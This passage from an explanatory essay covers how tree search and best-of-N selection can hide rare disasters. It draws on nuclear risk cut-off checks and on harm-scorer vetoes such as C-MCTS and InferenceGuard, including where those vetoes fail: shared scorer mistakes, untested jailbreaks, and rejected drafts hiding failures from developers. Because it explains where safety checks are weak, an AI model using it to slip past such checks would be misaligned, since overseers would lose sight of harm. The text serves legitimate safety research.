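A low prior doesn't make an opponent's reply safe to drop, so at opponent nodes the program can reserve some visits for replies that the normal rule would neglect. If it reserves 10% of visits and the opponent has 30 replies, it will try each of them once within 300 visits. In the earlier PUCT example, the program took about 444,000 visits to try a winning reply with a prior of 0.01%.

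Reserving visits makes the search shallower. On a line with four opponent nodes, only about 66% of simulations would follow the normal rule at all four. The program should leave the reserved visits out of the position's average unless they reveal a strong reply. Otherwise the average includes weak replies that the opponent would never play, which makes the position look safer than it is.

A few visits will expose an immediate loss but may miss a long winning sequence. Verification search in chess programs, which rechecks a doubtful result using real moves, can also miss such a sequence if it is too shallow.

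### How nuclear analysts check their cut-off

Engineers who assess the risk of nuclear plants have a similar pruning problem. They model how an accident could begin and which safety systems could then fail. This can produce far too many combinations to count, so they leave out accident sequences below some frequency, then lower that cutoff and recalculate. If the total hardly changes, they accept the result.

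Suppose that counting only accident sequences that each occur more than once in a billion years gives a total of 1.00 severe accidents per 100,000 years. Lowering the frequency limit tenfold raises the total to 1.08, a second tenfold reduction raises it to 1.10, and a third adds less than 0.01. The analysts can reasonably stop there. They need to check lower limits because a million omitted sequences, each occurring once in 100 billion years, would together add another accident per 100,000 years, doubling the first total.

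A limit on frequency alone works better here than in the gamble because all the sequences in one total lead to a similar kind of harm. *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide, describes two separate totals. Core damage frequency covers accidents that severely damage the fuel, and large early release frequency covers those that release radioactive material before emergency measures can take effect. Analysts can therefore check whether the second, smaller total has settled without the first obscuring it.

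A search program can copy the nuclear check by repeating the search with lower cut-offs. For action A, a cut-off of 1% gives a value of 100. At 0.1%, the program keeps the disaster and the value drops to −900.1. But if the disaster had a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a value of −100 million, the action's value would stay at 100 for cut-offs of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. A developer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the result had settled. The check is more reliable when many small sequences make up the neglected total, because the total then changes gradually as the cut-off falls, whereas one huge loss has no effect until the search includes it.

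The check also covers only sequences in the model. The NRC guide therefore calls for a systematic survey of possible hazards, so that analysts do not accidentally leave out a major source of risk. In separate guidance on uncertainty, the NRC treats the use of screening and simplified worst-case analyses as a form of "completeness uncertainty" that decision-makers need to understand.

### Giving a harm scorer a veto

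Many systems combine usefulness and harm in one score, so enough usefulness can outweigh harm. Suppose one answer scores 9 for usefulness and 0.3 for harm, and another scores 5 for usefulness and 0 for harm. If the system subtracts ten times the harm from the usefulness, the first answer ranks first, by 6 to 5. If it instead rejects any answer that scores above 0.1 for harm, it chooses the second, even if the first scores 100 for usefulness.

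The veto blocks only the disastrous answers that the harm scorer catches. In the earlier best-of-N example, the model wrote a disastrous answer 0.1% of the time, the usefulness scorer ranked it first, and best-of-64 returned it in 6.2% of cases. A harm scorer that catches 90% of these answers would reduce that to about 0.6%, which is still more than the 0.1% from a single draw without a veto. If the two scorers make the same mistakes, the veto catches even fewer. The pessimistic selection described earlier complements the veto because it limits how far a high score can promote an answer, but it doesn't check the answer for harm.

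Tree search can also use a veto. In *C-MCTS*, Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) train a safety critic before deployment and use it to prune unsafe branches during the search. They report higher rewards than earlier work and fewer violations of the cost limit when the planner's model is wrong.

When the program cuts a harmful outcome from the tree, it must still count the harm against any action that might lead there. Otherwise, the cut would make the action look better and hide the danger that the critic had found.

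Like best-of-N, a veto can hide the model's failures from its developers unless they keep the rejected drafts and read a sample of them.

### What "almost surely" covers

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies a veto to language models as they generate text. Its method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget of 10. A scorer assigns a penalty to each part of the text, and the program subtracts it from the budget.

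InferenceGuard is a form of beam search. A small network uses the language model's internal activity to predict whether each partial answer will stay within budget and how useful the finished answer will be. The program gives a very large penalty to any answer predicted to go over budget. If every candidate fails, it samples again and avoids the tokens used at the same positions in the failed attempts.

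The network's cut-off is 50%, so a partial answer with a 49% predicted chance of going over budget gets no penalty. The program does check the real total at the end. The training data consisted of five sampled answers per prompt, which would usually miss a harmful continuation that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

In mathematics, "almost surely" means with probability one, so the limit applies to every answer rather than to the average. A limit of 10 on the average would allow 99% of answers to have a cost of 0 and 1% to have a cost of 1,000.

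In the proof, going over budget has infinite cost. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite cost makes the average infinite, so any policy with a finite average cost must stay within budget with probability one. This includes the best possible policy, provided that some policy with a finite average cost exists. The theorem doesn't cover a practical program that samples a few continuations, relies on a trained network and uses a large finite penalty, or harm that the score doesn't reflect.

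InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within budget with Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training, so about 1 in 11 exceeded it. With Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training, it kept 100% within budget. If that result covers all 3,400 test prompts, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,100. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

InferenceGuard still outperformed the methods it was compared with, including ones that subtracted a weighted harm score. Those methods either exceeded the budget more often or were needlessly cautious with answers that were already safe.

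### Are the remedies worth the cost?

One objection to these methods is that they take too much computation. For Qian's rule, which prunes a branch only when its score is too far behind for scorer bias to explain the gap, the amount depends on how reliable the scores are. In simulations with 200 options, the rule was up to 7.22 times as efficient as a standard method when scores were reliable. With heavy noise and bias, it almost stopped pruning and was about a twentieth as efficient as the standard method.

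A developer can limit the extra computation by running the computationally heavy checks only on the action that the program is about to take. With 30 possible actions, checking one takes about a thirtieth of the work of checking them all. If the action fails the check, the program moves on to the next best. This may miss a good action that the search underrated, but it focuses the checks on the action whose hidden danger would do harm.

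Excessive caution is harder to avoid. CC-POMCP rejected nearly all its work, and the carbon-storage planner that used only failure estimates achieved nothing. Inaction can also be dangerous, for example when two aircraft are approaching each other. Tests should therefore count lost opportunities as well as failures, and designers can apply the strictest rules only to actions that are irreversible or poorly understood.

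Tiny, invented probabilities can also determine the decision. Suppose someone claims that an action has a 1 in 10^12 chance of causing a loss of 10^15. The product is 1,000, about the same as for action A's disaster, so the loss-weighted rule would keep it. CVaR over the worst 1% would count it as a loss of about 100,000. A 1% limit on the chance of failure would ignore it, but would also ignore A's real disaster.

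Keeping an outcome in the search only means examining it. Before it changes the decision, someone should ask whether its probability comes from past cases, a tested model or a guess, and whether the same guess applies to the alternatives, including doing nothing. If it does, it may cancel out when the options are compared. A designer can ignore all outcomes with a probability below some threshold, but this also excludes any real disasters below it.

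No pruning rule or risk measure can find an outcome that is missing from the model. Robust planning can assign some probability to an unspecified failure, but someone has to decide how much, how bad the failure would be and which actions it applies to. Surveys of possible hazards, tests in realistic conditions and limits on irreversible actions offer some protection that doesn't depend on the search.

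The table matches each remedy to the way of hiding a disaster that it addresses.

| Remedy | Way of hiding it addresses | Main cost or gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVaR, or limits on average cost or failure probability | None alone; they change the choice once the search has found the danger | Rarer dangers need many more samples |
| Importance sampling and splitting | Search misses an improbable outcome | Someone must know roughly where the danger lies |
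| Loss-weighted pruning | Search drops an improbable outcome | Needs a trustworthy bound on the loss |
| Repeating the search with a lower cut-off | Search drops an improbable outcome | One large, very rare loss can stay below every cut-off tried |
| Reserved visits and verification search | Search neglects a reply that looks weak | Less depth elsewhere |
| Robust sparse sampling | Search misses an outcome, or the model underestimates its probability | Needs the size and location of the model's errors |
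| Pruning margin for scorer bias | A wrong estimate removes a good branch | Little pruning when bias is large |
| Pessimistic selection | A wrong estimate promotes a bad output | Can still make a high-scoring bad output more common |
| Separate harm scorer with a veto | A wrong estimate makes a harmful option look good | False alarms, and mistakes that both scorers share |
| Keeping and sampling rejected outputs | Selection removes bad samples from the record | Storage and reading time |
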